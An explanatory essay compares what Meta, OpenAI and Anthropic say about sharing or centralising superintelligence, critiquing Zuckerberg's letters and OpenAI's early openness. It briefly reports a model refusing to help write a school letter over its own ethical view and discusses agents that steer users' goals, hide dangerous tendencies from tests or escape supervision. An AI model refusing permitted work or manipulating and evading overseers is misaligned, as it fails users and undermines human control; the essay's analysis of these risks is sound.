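# Distributed and centralised visions of superintelligence: what Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic say and what they do

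## What would it mean to share or centralise superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual work. No company claims to have built it in full, but some heads of AI companies expect it within a few years, and in the summer of 2026 three of them argued in public about who should hold it. Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes most of its money from advertising. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells subscriptions to its assistant, ChatGPT, and charges businesses to build on its models. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells its assistant, Claude, mostly to businesses and programmers.

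Zuckerberg made his case in the opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal* on 29 July and at greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his letter of 10 August, which asks whether superintelligence will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or a tool for everyone. He seems to imply that his rivals, Altman and Amodei, favour centralising it, which neither accepts. Altman (2026) had written in *Our principles* in April that power could lie with "a small handful of companies" or with people in general, and that the latter was much better. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that people who fear AI's dangers may give up too much liberty for safety, which Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, read as a criticism of Amodei. Yet Amodei worries in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that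 neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

So all three men oppose concentrated power. Battelle (2026), in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, a blog post published the same day as Zuckerberg's newspaper article, doubted that any technology executive would object to "individual empowerment and choice", and thought the real contest was over who owns the customer. He may be too cynical about their motives, but he is right that a principle everyone would endorse doesn't distinguish their positions. To distinguish them, we need to know what each man would share and with whom, and describing that requires some terms.

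### The basic terms

A company trains an AI model by feeding a neural network enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and adjusting the numbers inside the network until its outputs become useful. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is named for its roughly 120 billion weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

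With most well-known assistants, the developer keeps the weights and offers hosted access. The model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can limit, change or withdraw the service. Other models have open weights, which the developer publishes for download so that anyone can run and modify the model without asking. Companies often call such models open source, although the weights alone reveal little about the training data and code.

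Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models. Training uses a great deal of compute in one long effort, and running the model uses more with every answer. Two people with the same model weights can therefore be very unequal, because one may be able to afford to run ten thousand copies at once, or to leave the model working on a problem for a week. Amodei imagines advanced AI as a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, of whom ten million could work on military strategy and another ten million on weapons research. The available data centres would limit how many geniuses the country could have.

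Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rival states about its AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that compounding effects of this kind could turn a small lead into a much larger one. This makes sharing harder than it looks, because a company could give everyone its present model in good faith and still extend its lead if it were using a better, unreleased model to build an even better one.

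Amodei tends to avoid the word superintelligence. He prefers "powerful AI", meaning AI that is better than top human experts in most fields and able to act on its own, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". No single genius has to be beyond human comprehension, since the country's strength comes from numbers as well as talent. Superintelligence usually means something more advanced. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a Common Dreams news report from November 2026, defines it as AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain. Company leaders use the word loosely. Zuckerberg illustrates "personal superintelligence", his name for a highly capable agent that each person directs, with an agent that plans baking recipes for him and his daughter. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used the same noun on 22 November for a system that might be "1,000 times smarter"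 than people in every field. Arguments for giving billions of people a recipe planner do not automatically apply to the system Wang described, which may not be safe to share.

### Five questions about sharing

In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising AI": spreading its use, its development, its profits and its governance, meaning the say over how people build and use it. They note that these goals sometimes conflict. Open weights, for example, widen use and development, but if a parliament later votes that a model was too dangerous to publish, it cannot recall the copies. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) uses "democratic" more strictly. Under its definition, democratic systems must control or substantively influence the development, governance and alignment of AI (alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the intended goals),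 so cheap access for all would not be enough.

For the dispute over superintelligence, it helps to divide the issue slightly differently, into five questions: who may use the AI, who can keep running it if the developer objects, who has the strongest version, who owns the compute, and who decides on releases and rules. The list leaves out profits because people can receive dividends from a system they have no power over.

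A free assistant may have a billion users while one company hosts it and can alter it or switch it off. The table compares this case with a model that anyone can download and a model that several allied governments share.

| | Free assistant, hosted by one company | Downloadable model | Model shared among allied governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | A billion people, on the company's terms | Anyone who owns or rents suitable machines | Officials, and whomever the governments admit |
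| Who can keep running it if the developer objects? | Nobody | Everyone with a copy | Each government that holds the weights |
| Who has the strongest version? | The company | Often the developer, which may hold back a better model | The governments or the company that builds it for them |
| Who owns the compute? | The company and its cloud suppliers | Users and cloud firms for running it; the developer for training | The governments, or companies on their territory |
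| Who decides on releases and rules? | The company, within the law | The developer until release; each user afterwards, within the law | The governments, by whatever procedure they agree on |

The free assistant is about as widely shared as a product can be, but one company decides the other four questions. Suppose it stops the assistant from helping with legal complaints, or gives free users a weaker model. A billion people would then have a different assistant, with no copy of the old one. They could switch to a competitor, which limits the company's power as long as there is a competitor of similar quality. Privacy would not change this much. Zuckerberg promises a mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user tells the agent, but the company could still change or end the service.

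A downloadable model makes its users independent of the developer. Their copies keep working if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its mind or comes under pressure from a government. Copies also keep working for people with bad intentions, who can try to train away the model's safeguards. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model in 2025, but Wheatley reports that, as of August 2026, its most powerful models remained closed and Anthropic had published no weights. Someone running gpt-oss on her own machine can use it against OpenAI's wishes, but she can't match the company's capabilities, because OpenAI has better models and vastly more compute to run them on.

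The shared government model goes beyond anything Amodei has proposed in detail. In his essay, he asks democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries, but he leaves open who would hold the weights. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he spoke of "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments (the exchange appears in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). Much would depend on where the weights are held. If every member state holds them, each can keep using the model when the others object, and thieves have more places to steal from. If the model sits in one country's data centre and the allies connect to it, they depend on that country for access, as users of the free assistant depend on its provider.

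Ordinary people might never use such a model. Yet it is the only arrangement in the table that gives voters in member states a formal say, through their governments, in decisions about release and use. The free assistant is open to many more people but gives voters no such say. Both arrangements could be called "distributed", so the word alone doesn't show whether use or control is shared.

A company that consults the public gives it power only if the company has to follow answers it dislikes. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Obsolete, a publication that opposes building superintelligence, objects that Anthropic alone chose whether and how to use the answers.

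### How to test a public statement

Each of the leaders suspects the others of posturing. In a November 2026 post, Amodei complained of unnamed chief executives who repeat phrases like "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a harsher phrase from the same post, "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Anyone can judge a company, including Anthropic, by whether its products reflect what it says, and there are three ways to do this.

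Zuckerberg wants everyone to have superintelligence, but later in the same letter he expects that those who defend society against criminals will have more compute than the public and "in some cases" more advanced models too. Altman wants to empower everyone, but he can imagine periods when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Such exceptions don't make the general promise false, since a free society can have police with better tools than burglars. But they do limit the promise, so it matters who decides when they apply.

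Another way is to compare the statement with conduct, but it is easy to change the question partway through. The dispute that provoked Amodei's post is an example. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported from unnamed sources that many inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent systems, and recalled that Amodei had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. As Castro explains, Amodei distinguishes between an AI that governs society and an AI that carries out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car. On that reading, his February remark is consistent with his denial.

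A second comparison is harder to dismiss. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), an AFP report, sets Amodei's statement that it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously" beside the company's stock-market filing, in which Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each version speeds up the next. Writing code under human direction is not full autonomy, so the two statements do not flatly contradict each other either. But Amodei did not say where full autonomy begins. Until he does, hardly anything short of complete automation could count against him, so the lack of a contradiction does not show that his commitment restricts what Anthropic does.

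A company's choices are most informative when it has to give something up to make them. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, calls a statement or action a costly signal if the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss by backing down. Its researchers list four mechanisms. A company can tie its hands by making a promise before an audience that will punish a breach. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by spending on testing facilities. It can take on installment costs, which fall due later, for example by submitting to continuing checks on how it uses its chips. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front and may recover over time. By this measure, a company sends a strong signal when it publishes the weights of its best model, since competitors get for nothing what it could have sold, and a weaker signal when it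 publishes a less capable one. Zuckerberg's promise in August to resume releasing "some open source models soon" ties his hands rather loosely, because Meta still chooses which models to release and when.

None of this shows directly what anyone believes, because public statements are made with audiences in mind. Amodei wrote his post a week after Anthropic's record-setting stock market debut. A filing that presents acceleration as a strength suits investors, while a post that accepts limits on it suits the public and its legislators. Statements also reach recruits, and many AI researchers care what their employer stands for. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing decisions to machines feeds a political backlash, which gives them a reason to praise human control whether or not they would build differently. Conduct is just as hard to interpret. A company may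 keep its weights secret to prevent misuse or to protect its revenue, and usually both reasons favour secrecy. A company that earns its money elsewhere may publish weights out of principle, or because free models hurt rivals that make their money selling access. A bad motive does not refute an argument, but it does mean that the argument has to be judged without relying on the speaker's sincerity.

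Patell and Guest identify a deeper difficulty, writing about the American government and its adversaries. An actor sends signals today while others can still constrain it. If AI later made it far more powerful, sums of money that look enormous now could seem trivial to it, and its past good behaviour might predict little. The people in charge may also change, or the same people may come to want other things once they can have them. Patell and Guest therefore distinguish "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make the feared behaviour difficult or impossible even for an actor who has come to want it. The argument applies imperfectly to companies, which, unlike a superpower, have courts and a government above them. Still, a firm far ahead in self-improving AI would need its customers and investors less than it does now. Of the things AI companies do now, publishing a model's weights probably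 comes nearest to a foreclosure guarantee, though only for that model, because no later chief executive can recall them. A pledge of free hosted access for billions is not such a guarantee, because the company could later withdraw the access.

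## Would a superintelligence for everyone keep power balanced, as Meta argues?

Zuckerberg first set out his position a year before the arguments of summer 2026, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, that superintelligence was "now in sight", and that the question was what to use it for. He said unnamed others in the industry wanted to direct it "centrally" towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to "live on a dole of its output". Meta would instead bring personal superintelligence to everyone. He expected people to use it mainly through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does.

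The glasses attracted some mockery. *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that other executives talk about curing cancer or colonising Mars, which a limitless supply of smarter-than-human intelligence might achieve. It also quotes a more serious objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. If everyone gets superintelligence, business owners get it too, and they will automate other people's work if they can. Most people could end up on the dole without anyone directing AI centrally, because millions of employers could bring that about separately.

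Zuckerberg gives a partial answer in Meta's longer letter of August 2026. He argues that compute will always be finite, so a company that uses it to replace a worker gives up whatever it might have invented with the same chips. If the inventions are valuable enough, compute will be expensive, and it will make sense to leave a lot of ordinary work to people. That is a reasonable basis for expecting jobs to survive, but they could survive at low pay, since no employer would pay a bookkeeper much more than it costs to run the AI that could replace her.

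Zuckerberg now calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety", but the 2025 letter does not mention it.

His view of open source changed as well. In 2025 he promised to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". A year later he wrote that society should be "extremely careful" about restricting what individuals can do with AI, because restrictions lead to centralisation. From the standpoint of the balance of power, he thinks the most dangerous thing leading labs could do is train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralisation worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about". His commitments have changed less than his reasoning, since he still promises to publish only "some" open models.

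### The argument in four steps

Without its examples, the argument of August 2026 runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold conflicting values, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others' and could not be benevolent to everyone.
2. If a few people, companies or governments hold superintelligence, or if AI itself holds the power, everyone else will be worse off.
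3. If everyone has superintelligence, people with competing interests will check one another, and they will also check businesses and governments.
4. Those checks are enough to keep the future safe, so the best safety policy is to spread superintelligence as widely as possible.

The claim about values is true but proves less than it seems to. A country's laws also favour some values over others, and nobody expects them to be benevolent to everyone. People who disagree can live under the same laws because the laws leave a lot to private choice and voters can change them. A single AI system might, in principle, leave people just as much choice. It is frightening because nobody could vote it out or overpower it, which is a worry about power rather than values. Zuckerberg more or less agrees, since he writes that the issue is the balance of power and has nothing to do with any "technological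 principle".

Zuckerberg's rivals also regard concentrated control as dangerous. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" because he runs one. He and Zuckerberg disagree about whether giving everyone access to superintelligence would create checks on power, and whether those checks would be enough.

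### The lawyer, the hacker and the business

Zuckerberg defends universal access with three thought experiments. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. One person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, it would help to harden and update every system. A single business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but if everyone had it, the market would be more dynamic than today's.

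In each example, he compares one party having superintelligence with everyone having it. He leaves out what seems the most likely outcome, that everyone has some and a few have far more. His own plan would produce this, since Meta would give billions of people a free version and sell extra compute to those who can pay. It therefore matters how well each example holds up when access is unequal.

The lawyer example holds up best. Suppose a tenant's free AI agent can spend a few minutes on her case, while her landlord's agent spends a week studying every judgment the judge has written. If the tenant has no lawyer today, she is still much better off than before, and if she has her rent receipts, even a much more intelligent agent can't change the fact that she paid. Legal skill has diminishing returns in simple cases. In a complicated patent dispute, where each extra week of work turns up new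 arguments, the richer side would probably keep winning more often than it should.

Business is different because competition is relative. An adviser that every shop has gives no shop an edge, so success would depend more on things that competitors cannot copy, such as capital, customer data, a trusted brand or extra compute. Customers might get better and cheaper goods while ownership became more concentrated. Zuckerberg instead expects many more companies, with small teams running them at significant scale. That could happen too, but we can't tell from the thought experiment, because it compares only a world where one business has superintelligence with a world where all businesses are equal.

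In cybersecurity, a lot depends on timing. Defenders have to close every hole because attackers need only one. Universal access helps defenders find the holes, but a hospital with ten-year-old software also has to install the repairs. Zuckerberg says his claim will be "definitively true" once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which leaves open what happens in the years before then. He has evidence for the general direction. Open-source software has benefited from having many people look for flaws, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open models to patch its systems after a security incident. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group critical of Meta, also thinks people will need open AI to protect things like voting systems.

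But there are other ways to lose security. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. This happened because developers failed to control their own systems, not because anyone had a monopoly on cybersecurity. Spreading access more evenly would not have prevented the hacks, though it may help victims recover.

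Inequality also begins before anyone buys extra compute. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president for civil rights until March 2025, points out in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and 33% of people worldwide have no internet access. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two scholars in Singapore, write in the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* that access in Southeast Asia depends on electricity, chips and telecommunications, and on how well a model understands local languages.

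Even if everyone had an equally good agent, people might not keep a powerful institution in check. Zuckerberg compares the balance of power he envisions to the one in democratic government. In a democracy, officials have legal powers to block one another, so a court can strike down a law and a parliament can refuse a budget. A million people with agents have no such power unless they act together, whereas a company or ministry can direct all its agents towards one aim from the start. Personal agents might make it far easier for people to organise, which would strengthen his case considerably, but he says little about this.

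### When attack is easier than defence

Amodei's essay, which appeared seven months before the August letter, makes probably the most serious argument against universal access. Killing a great many people takes both motive and ability. The people who could make and release a plague today are mostly highly trained biologists with good careers and a lot to lose, and hardly any of them want to, while the "disturbed loner" who might want to lacks the skill. Amodei welcomes the idea of a genius in everyone's pocket, but fears that it would give the loner a virologist's ability by guiding him through the work step by step, over weeks or months, as technical support would.

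Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million wants to kill on that scale and that 30,000 people have the necessary skill. The chance that at least one of those 30,000 wants to do it is about 0.3%. If an AI gave the skill to three billion users, about 300 of them would want to do it. Safeguards and the difficulty of laboratory work would reduce that number, but only one attack has to succeed.

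Checks and balances don't help much against such a person, because they work by deterring people or undoing the damage. Someone willing to die is hard to deter, and Amodei argues that a biological attack does damage faster than people can repair it, because a pathogen spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly. He is more hopeful about cybersecurity, where he thinks defence could keep up with attacks given enough investment.

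In Meta's letter, Zuckerberg responds to such worries partly by predicting that society's defenders will have an advantage in compute. That advantage should help a lot against hackers but less against a contagious disease. Even if a model could design a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to manufacture, test and administer it. Zuckerberg wants regulators to approve new treatments faster, which would shorten the delay without removing it.

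Zuckerberg also expects that governments will find it easier to control physical materials than the spread of knowledge. Amodei likewise wants companies that make genetic material to order to be required to screen those orders. But he reports that the United States had no such requirement, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. So Zuckerberg's defence is sensible, but it was not in place when Amodei wrote, and Zuckerberg doesn't suggest delaying wide access until it is.

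He also argues from history that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a serious scale, perhaps because there is no money in it. If he is right, we are safe mostly because few people want to do it, and AI does not change that very much. Amodei thinks such attacks have been rare largely because few people have the skill, in which case universal access to superintelligence would remove that protection. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had the motive, but by his account they were unable to make contagious weapons.

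Neither Amodei nor Zuckerberg can settle this. Amodei concedes that attackers may lack the patience for a project of several months, or may dislike a weapon that would probably infect them, although he calls this "very flimsy protection". His evidence for the effect of AI itself comes from Anthropic's own tests, which suggested by mid-2025 that its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. This estimate is tentative, and a real attack would involve many more steps than a test. Still, if Amodei is wrong, researchers and patients lose some useful help from AI, whereas millions of people may die if Zuckerberg is wrong.

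That makes Zuckerberg's last reply the weakest. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". That is reasonable for fraud, spam and most hacking, where early cases are small and teach us something, but not for a pandemic, especially one that began with help from downloaded weights that nobody can recall. Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes the same complaint in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, writing that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of". He draws a comparison with *House of the Dragon*, a television series in which one family's monopoly on dragons brings a brutal peace and a split in the family brings civil war. No one there, he notes, proposes giving every individual a dragon in the name of safety. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a dragon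 has few uses apart from burning people and most of what a personal agent does would be harmless, but a few dangerous uses would be enough to cause a disaster.

Amodei also objects that a balance of power might not protect people from their own governments. Several great powers might each have AI that the others cannot defeat, and each might use it to repress its own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This objection applies to a balance among governments, or among a few companies that answer to them. It applies less directly to Zuckerberg's main proposal, because Amodei's explanation is that citizens in this scenario would have no powerful AI with which to defend themselves, and Zuckerberg wants to give it to them. But a government would have little to fear from citizens' AI agents if it could order the company that supplies them to withdraw them, or could run a thousand times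 as many itself.

### Aligned with whom?

Zuckerberg's confidence rests partly on an unusual view of alignment. He claims that most labs treat it as a way to enforce one central set of values, and gives the example of a leading model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. At Meta, he says, alignment should mean that an agent shares "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety boundaries.

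He then argues that the market will test whether companies have achieved this. People won't hand their secrets and important tasks to an agent they don't trust, and they won't trust one that acts against their interests. So if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He thinks this should be "sufficient" for the checks and balances that will keep everyone safe.

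This argument has some merit. Billions of users would try things that no testing team would think of, and a company whose agent kept booking the wrong flights would lose customers. Wide use is therefore good evidence that a system lacks common, visible and annoying faults.

Widespread use is weak evidence that the agents serve people's interests, because people use plenty of things that don't. Billions of people use Meta's apps, so by Zuckerberg's reasoning we might conclude that Facebook and Instagram had long been aligned with them. But Newton describes the apps as "more tolerated than they are admired", and reports that New Mexico has designated the company a public nuisance over dangers to children and that four states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties. People stay because their friends are there, because the service is free, or out of habit. An agent that had managed someone's health,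 money and family calendar for five years would be even harder to leave.

Users can also judge only what they see. Amodei warns that a dangerous tendency might arise in training and not appear in tests or small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances. If an agent plans meals and tidies inboxes without trouble, we still know little about how it would behave with control of a power grid or a chance to escape supervision. Under the letter's test, we would also learn that alignment had failed only after billions of people had come to depend on the agents.

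An agent that serves a person's goals perfectly may still do harm if those goals are harmful. Austin asks what happens if people value bullying and misinformation, or want help to justify the oppression of an entire community. Zuckerberg's legal and safety boundaries are supposed to deal with such people, but someone has to decide where the boundaries lie. With a hosted agent, that is mostly the company, so its values still influence what the agent does. Austin adds that Meta doesn't even apply its social networks' rules against harassment to its open models.

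An agent may also change what its owner wants. Amodei imagines a personalised agent that uses years of knowledge about someone to shape all their opinions, and he thinks it would be far more powerful than the propaganda people fear from TikTok today. He worries mostly about dictators, but says that AI companies could do something similar to their own users. Austin describes a more ordinary version, in which advertisers fund a free assistant that steers people towards their products. If an agent can gradually bring people's goals into line with its own advice, it will pass the test of serving those goals, and its users' reports of satisfaction will be honest.

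Zuckerberg's definition also leaves out the most powerful system he expects companies to build. Any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is, he writes, "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". That is debatable, because engineers could set the goal and let the AI work out how to reach it. He does not think this is harmful in itself as long as people direct most of the world's AI. He suggests that labs watch the system's objectives and "coordinate and adjust" if they see signs of harmful behaviour. But he calculates that such a system might use compute so efficiently that it outweighed everyone else combined. The adoption test does not assess this system, since billions of people would have been scrutinising a different one.

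### Power that stays at the centre

In his letter, Zuckerberg accepts more central power than its slogans suggest. He proposes that leading labs give the American government intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and technical staff to help officials find and repair weaknesses in critical systems. He also thinks the government should potentially have "some period of advantage" in using advanced models.

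Zuckerberg denies that giving the government early access to checkpoints would cause an imbalance of power. But Meta's letter calls even a two-month lead over rival labs "incredibly valuable". If two months matter that much between companies, they must also matter between a government and its citizens, and the government would get a new head start with every model. An unfinished model is usually weaker than the finished one, which reduces the advantage, and there is a good case for repairing the electricity grid before criminals can use the same tool. Still, Zuckerberg proposes no limits on what else officials might do with the checkpoints. Amodei, who may seem the more centralising of the two, says even democratic governments must never use AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda.

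Zuckerberg also wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips, which he says have slowed foreign labs. Those controls also hold back people in the countries concerned, who are presumably part of "everyone". His reason for keeping them is that the leading AI nations will determine how far democratic values spread. Amodei reasons similarly, but his conclusion is not quite the same. Zuckerberg wants American models to lead by spreading around the world, and he opposes banning foreign open models at home, arguing that a ban would leave Americans with worse AI and more centralised control.

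In TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto*, the reviewer finds a "glaring contradiction" between Zuckerberg's opposition to centralisation and the leading role he gives to the US, its allies and Meta. The two positions are strictly compatible, because he promised only a balance that favours individuals, not equality. But he also relies on a stronger state, so he can no longer argue that distribution alone makes superintelligence safe. Safety would depend on both widespread access and a better-equipped authority, and we would need to know who checks that authority.

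Zuckerberg also wants the large labs and cloud companies to own enough compute to serve everyone, and to reserve most of it for people's own goals. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, shares his aim but dislikes the plan. In a round-up that Shimabukuro (2026) wrote with Claude's help, Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system, and compares Meta's offer to "home ownership in a company town". Trajano and Luyt make a similar point with history. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries as a way to give everyone information. They consider Facebook the main beneficiary, and recall that UN investigators documented its role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. They claim only that a company can widen access and its own power at the same time, not that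 subsidised access caused the violence there.

### Right argument, wrong messenger?

The letter's most sympathetic readers tend to judge it separately from its author. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick, who has campaigned for a decentralised internet for years, agrees with Zuckerberg's warnings about concentrated power. He also agrees that America should not restrict foreign open models and that developers should be free to train models on the outputs of other models (distillation). But he blames Zuckerberg more than anyone for turning an open web into closed platforms, and recalls that Facebook sued a company that tried to build on top of it. Masnick writes that Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentration at almost exactly the moment when Meta "stopped being the concentration of power that mattered".

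Others are harsher about Meta's motive. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Meta*, thinks Meta has no all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, observes that Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects this year, and that a superintelligence for every human being is a market large enough "to justify any amount of spending". Newton contrasts Meta's praise of democracy with its political spending, which he puts at $65 million planned for 2026, partly to fight state regulation of AI. He also reports that Louisiana officials held no public meetings before unveiling the deal for the data centre that Zuckerberg presents as a model for local communities.

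The letter is also a plan, though, in which Meta distributes the agents. The plan works only if Meta keeps the agents serving their users' interests even when it could make more money by doing otherwise. Meta's past conduct on this point is not encouraging. That record matters less for open weights, since people who have downloaded a model don't need to trust Meta not to change it.

Adam Thierer, writing in *National Review* and quoted in The Week, defends the letter on different grounds. He is tired of people treating AI systems as "hypothetical catastrophes just waiting to happen", and would rather allow experiments and deal with problems as they arise. He is probably right about most uses of AI, such as the recipe planner, the tutor and the lawyer, where someone can notice and correct mistakes. But like Zuckerberg's promise to adjust, his approach assumes that we will still be able to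 correct the worst mistake.

Lane, of Fight for the Future, argues that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open source. He therefore hopes for "as much competition as possible" among developers, a conclusion that Zuckerberg avoids. Competition would spread the power to build AI as well as the power to use it, which would balance power better than anything in the letter. It would also mean more companies training systems that they might fail to control. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI's dangers, doubts that Meta or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced development. But a pause needs an authority strong enough to enforce it on every lab, and Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated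 power applies to that authority too.

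## What does OpenAI promise when it promises AI for everyone?

OpenAI began with an argument much like the one Zuckerberg makes now. Altman, Elon Musk and a small group of researchers founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, partly to get ahead of Google, which owned DeepMind, the leading AI lab of the time. In May 2015 Altman had suggested to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces these messages, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

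But Altman planned to leave the decisions to a small group. In the same June email, he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and the internet billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

### Many AIs to check one another

In public, the founders argued that wide distribution would make AI safer. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which they preferred many competing AI systems to a few controlled by big corporations, because the good systems would stop the bad ones. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman telling the journalist Steven Levy that AI should be "freely available to everyone". He reasoned that most humans are good and together can contain a Dr. Evil, so many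 AIs would probably contain the occasional bad one. In the part of the interview that appears in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Musk said he wanted AI to be an extension of each person, as email and phone apps already are, rather than "a large central intelligence".

The AIs can check one another only if they are independent and roughly equal in strength. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, more or less said so in March 2016, when he drafted answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*. If there were many agents "with about the same capabilities", he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Copies of one company's hosted assistant don't meet these conditions very well, because the company controls them all.

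The founders attached a condition to the promise. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the founding announcement on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely" and reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The omission may not mean much, because *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay from the same month that the Future of Life Institute republished, already quotes the shorter version. OpenAI may therefore have changed the sentence within days.

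### What "open" meant

OpenAI also said in the announcement that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI wrote in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to share openly. Most readers would have taken this to mean that OpenAI would give away the technology itself.

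Privately, the founders had a narrower idea. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is hidden in the published emails, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and sent him *Should AI Be Open?*. The essay describes an imaginary world whose leaders are so afraid of one country monopolising atomic weapons that they post instructions for a homemade bomb to every household. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that if AI improves very suddenly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind first. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI after its built", and it was "totally OK to not share the science".

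Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange that March to show that he had known all along. The exchange is fairly strong evidence about Musk, but it is less helpful to OpenAI's reputation, because Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Researchers who like to publish would have found an open laboratory more attractive, and some of them presumably expected it to stay open.

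Sutskever's argument is reasonable and resembles Amodei's case against giving everyone a virologist's skill, but it undermines the founders' argument for distribution. If outsiders cannot build the AI, there will not be many independent AIs to restrain a bad one. Brockman told the fact-checker both that OpenAI might stop giving away its research and that it would always give away "all the benefits". Benefits could mean medicines, cheap services or the use of an assistant, and a company can provide all of these while remaining the only one able to make them.

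### The fear of one person in charge

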